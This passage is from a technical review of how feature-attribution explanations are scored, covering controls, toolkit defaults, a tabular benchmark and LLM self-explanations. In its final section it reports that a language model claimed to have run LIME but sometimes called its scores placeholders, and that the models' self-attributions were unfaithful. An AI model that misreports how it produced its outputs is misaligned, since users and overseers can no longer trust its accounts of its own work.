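| Spread across inputs | Number of inputs, the median and the worst cases | A good average can hide very bad cases |
| Controls | Scores of a constant and a random attribution | They show whether a good score means anything |

Both controls are necessary because a stability measure can give random attributions poor scores and still give constant ones good scores. The gradient's mean infidelity of 0.00004 in the earlier test on the unit square means little by itself, but it is one-fifteenth that of the constant (0.5, 0.5) and one-twentieth of the 0.0008 that random entries between 0 and 1 would get. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) proposes a control that takes less computation, which is to compare an attribution's score with that of its inverse.

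Readers need to know which perturbation was used, because the choice can change insertion and deletion scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluated image explainers with two ways of altering pixels for this reason. It used 1,000 images for fidelity but only 100 for average sensitivity, which took much more computation, so readers also need the number of inputs for each score.

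*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared standard explainers with versions adapted to the rules of network traffic. To score fidelity, it replaced the top-ranked features with their averages and correlated the attributions with the change in output. For LIME, the correlation changed sign in five of 12 comparisons, including every one that involved a deep neural network. According to the paper, such a score evaluates the replacement procedure as well as the ranking. An average value may be impossible in real traffic, so a negative correlation doesn't by itself show that the explainer is wrong.

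Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist in July 2026. They ask for the network and the exact output being explained, the definition of a feature and any changes made for display, the baseline, the meaning of a feature's absence, and the explainer's path or sampling method. They also ask for the mathematical properties the explainer satisfies, its computing budget and seeds, a randomisation test, at least one fidelity or stability score of each kind, and the known failures that could apply.

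Their checklist is better for documenting the explainer. An evaluator should also adopt its first two items, because explaining a probability is different from explaining the raw score behind it, and attributions for pixels can't be compared with attributions for regions. But the checklist gives little guidance on documenting the scores. A study could satisfy it by reporting one max-sensitivity value without the norm, the search budget or the score of a constant attribution.

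### Toolkits and their defaults

Software makes it easy to compute these scores without noticing the settings. *Quantus*, an open-source Python toolkit, has the broadest coverage. Its *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists six categories of scores, with 12 scores for fidelity alone, including infidelity, faithfulness correlation and ROAD. The "robustness" category contains the local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and average sensitivity.

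Scores with the same name can measure different things. The toolkit's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes its "Sufficiency" as the extent to which similar explanations have the same predicted label. This is closer to Dasgupta and colleagues' consistency than to DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency score.

The official *Getting Started* guide creates the max-sensitivity score without specifying any settings, so a user who copies the example gets the Quantus defaults of 200 random neighbours, a noise bound of 0.2 and no rescaling of attributions. Without rescaling, the score favours explainers that produce small attribution values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.2 is a fifth of the whole range, which is too large for the two inputs to count as nearly identical. The function also includes a norm for a denominator, which Yeh and colleagues' max-sensitivity doesn't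 have, so values from different software may not be comparable. By default, the function returns a separate score for each input, which makes it easy to report the spread.

Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions* describes an option that returns a missing value if a perturbation changes the prediction. This avoids penalising an attribution for following a real change in the decision. But the missing values will cluster near the decision boundary, where people are most likely to dispute a decision. Anyone who uses the option should report how many inputs it removed.

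To score stability, Captum, a library for PyTorch networks, searches a box around the input by default, but users can supply another shape. For infidelity, Captum's documentation recommends using marks of 0 and 1, as Yeh and colleagues did, when the attributions are contributions, and the actual size of each change when they are rates.

OpenXAI computes PGI and PGU for fidelity and the relative scores for stability. Its default noise of 0.1 and its default per-unit version of Integrated Gradients are worth checking, because both caused the problems described earlier.

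### Five scores on tabular data

Pereira and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation, using Captum to generate the attributions and Quantus to score them. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each of 32 datasets. From each dataset they took up to five cases per class that all three models got right, and up to five that all three got wrong. They used the same cases for every explainer.

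Besides the two sensitivity scores, they used two fidelity scores and a measure of complexity. Faithfulness estimate correlates the attributions with the changes in output when features change. Selectivity is similar to deletion. The table gives the range of averages across ten groups of models, sorted by accuracy, for cases that all the models got right:

| Explainer | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
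|---|---|---|
| Feature Ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | -0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

Feature Ablation is far ahead on the first score, but the explainers are nearly tied on the second, never differing by more than 0.041 within a group. Pereira and colleagues suspect that Feature Ablation does so well on the first because both the explainer and the score alter features and record the change in output. If so, a high score shows little more than that the software gives the same answer twice.

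They attribute LIME's poor result to the size of its neighbourhood, but the units of its attributions probably contributed too, because their LIME returned slopes. If a feature has a positive slope and a below-average value, replacing that value with the average *raises* the output, so the test penalises LIME for a correct slope.

Their stability settings are also questionable. They made 20 neighbours per input, with a lower bound of 0.01 and an upper bound of 0.05. If those bounds limit the noise added to each feature, every neighbour has a higher value than the original in every feature. In the running example, all such neighbours of (0.6, 0.5) would be farther from the kink, so the gradient would get a perfect score however many the search tried.

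The complexity score is the entropy of the attribution, which is high when the attribution is spread over many features. Its correlation with the number of features in the dataset was 0.71, partly because the highest possible entropy is the logarithm of the number of features. Dividing the score by this maximum would make it easier to compare across datasets.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that explanation quality depends more on the dataset's complexity than on the model's accuracy. Their ranking of explainers is less certain because of the differences in units and the overlap between explainer and score. Also scoring a random attribution would have helped, especially for selectivity, where it would show whether the three nearly equal results are good or uninformative.

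### Attributions that language models give for their own answers

A language model can also produce an attribution itself, if asked to score how much each part of the input mattered. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested such attributions on record matching, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. They used Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets, including three new ones that the models couldn't have seen in training. The models scored either whole fields, such as a camera's name, or single words.

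Each model answered three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request with ten worked examples. In this study, stability means agreement between attributions from different prompts, not from nearby inputs. For Claude and Llama, the rank correlation was often between 0 and 0.5, where 1 is full agreement. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6. A model's scores for fields also often had little relation to its scores for the words in them.

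To measure fidelity, Teofili and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the highest-ranked, and computed the area under the curve of the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy. A smaller area indicates higher fidelity. They compared the models' own attributions with those of two explainers designed for record matching, which alter the records and query the model again. The results varied little across five runs of each experiment.

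| Source of the attribution | Area, whole fields | Area, single words |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| Separate explainers | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |

The separate explainers did significantly better in every comparison. When the researchers asked the models how they had calculated their scores, Claude replied that it had used a rule of thumb rather than a formal method. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME but sometimes called its numbers placeholders. Llama's descriptions changed from record to record.

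The evidence for weak fidelity is fairly strong, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret. The separate explainers work by altering features, so a removal test suits them. The study has no random ranking for comparison, so it doesn't show how much information the models' own attributions contain. The test also measures accuracy instead of agreement with the model's original answer. If that answer is wrong, removing the feature responsible may correct it and raise the F1 score, which counts against a faithful attribution. This matters most for the paper's finding that Claude's attributions were much less faithful when its answers were wrong, because the test may have produced part of that difference.

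The instability is also ambiguous because a new prompt can change how a model makes its decision, so two different attributions could both be correct. Running the same removal test on both prompts, one record at a time, would help distinguish a change in the model's behaviour from an unreliable attribution.

Separate explainers require many language model queries, one for each altered record. Teofili and colleagues' method, Ellmer, collects the features that a model ranks highest under the three prompts and tests only those. It came close to the separate explainers on fidelity while using between a tenth and a hundredth as many tokens (the units of text that models process). A model's own attribution can therefore help identify which features to test, even if it is a poor explanation by itself.
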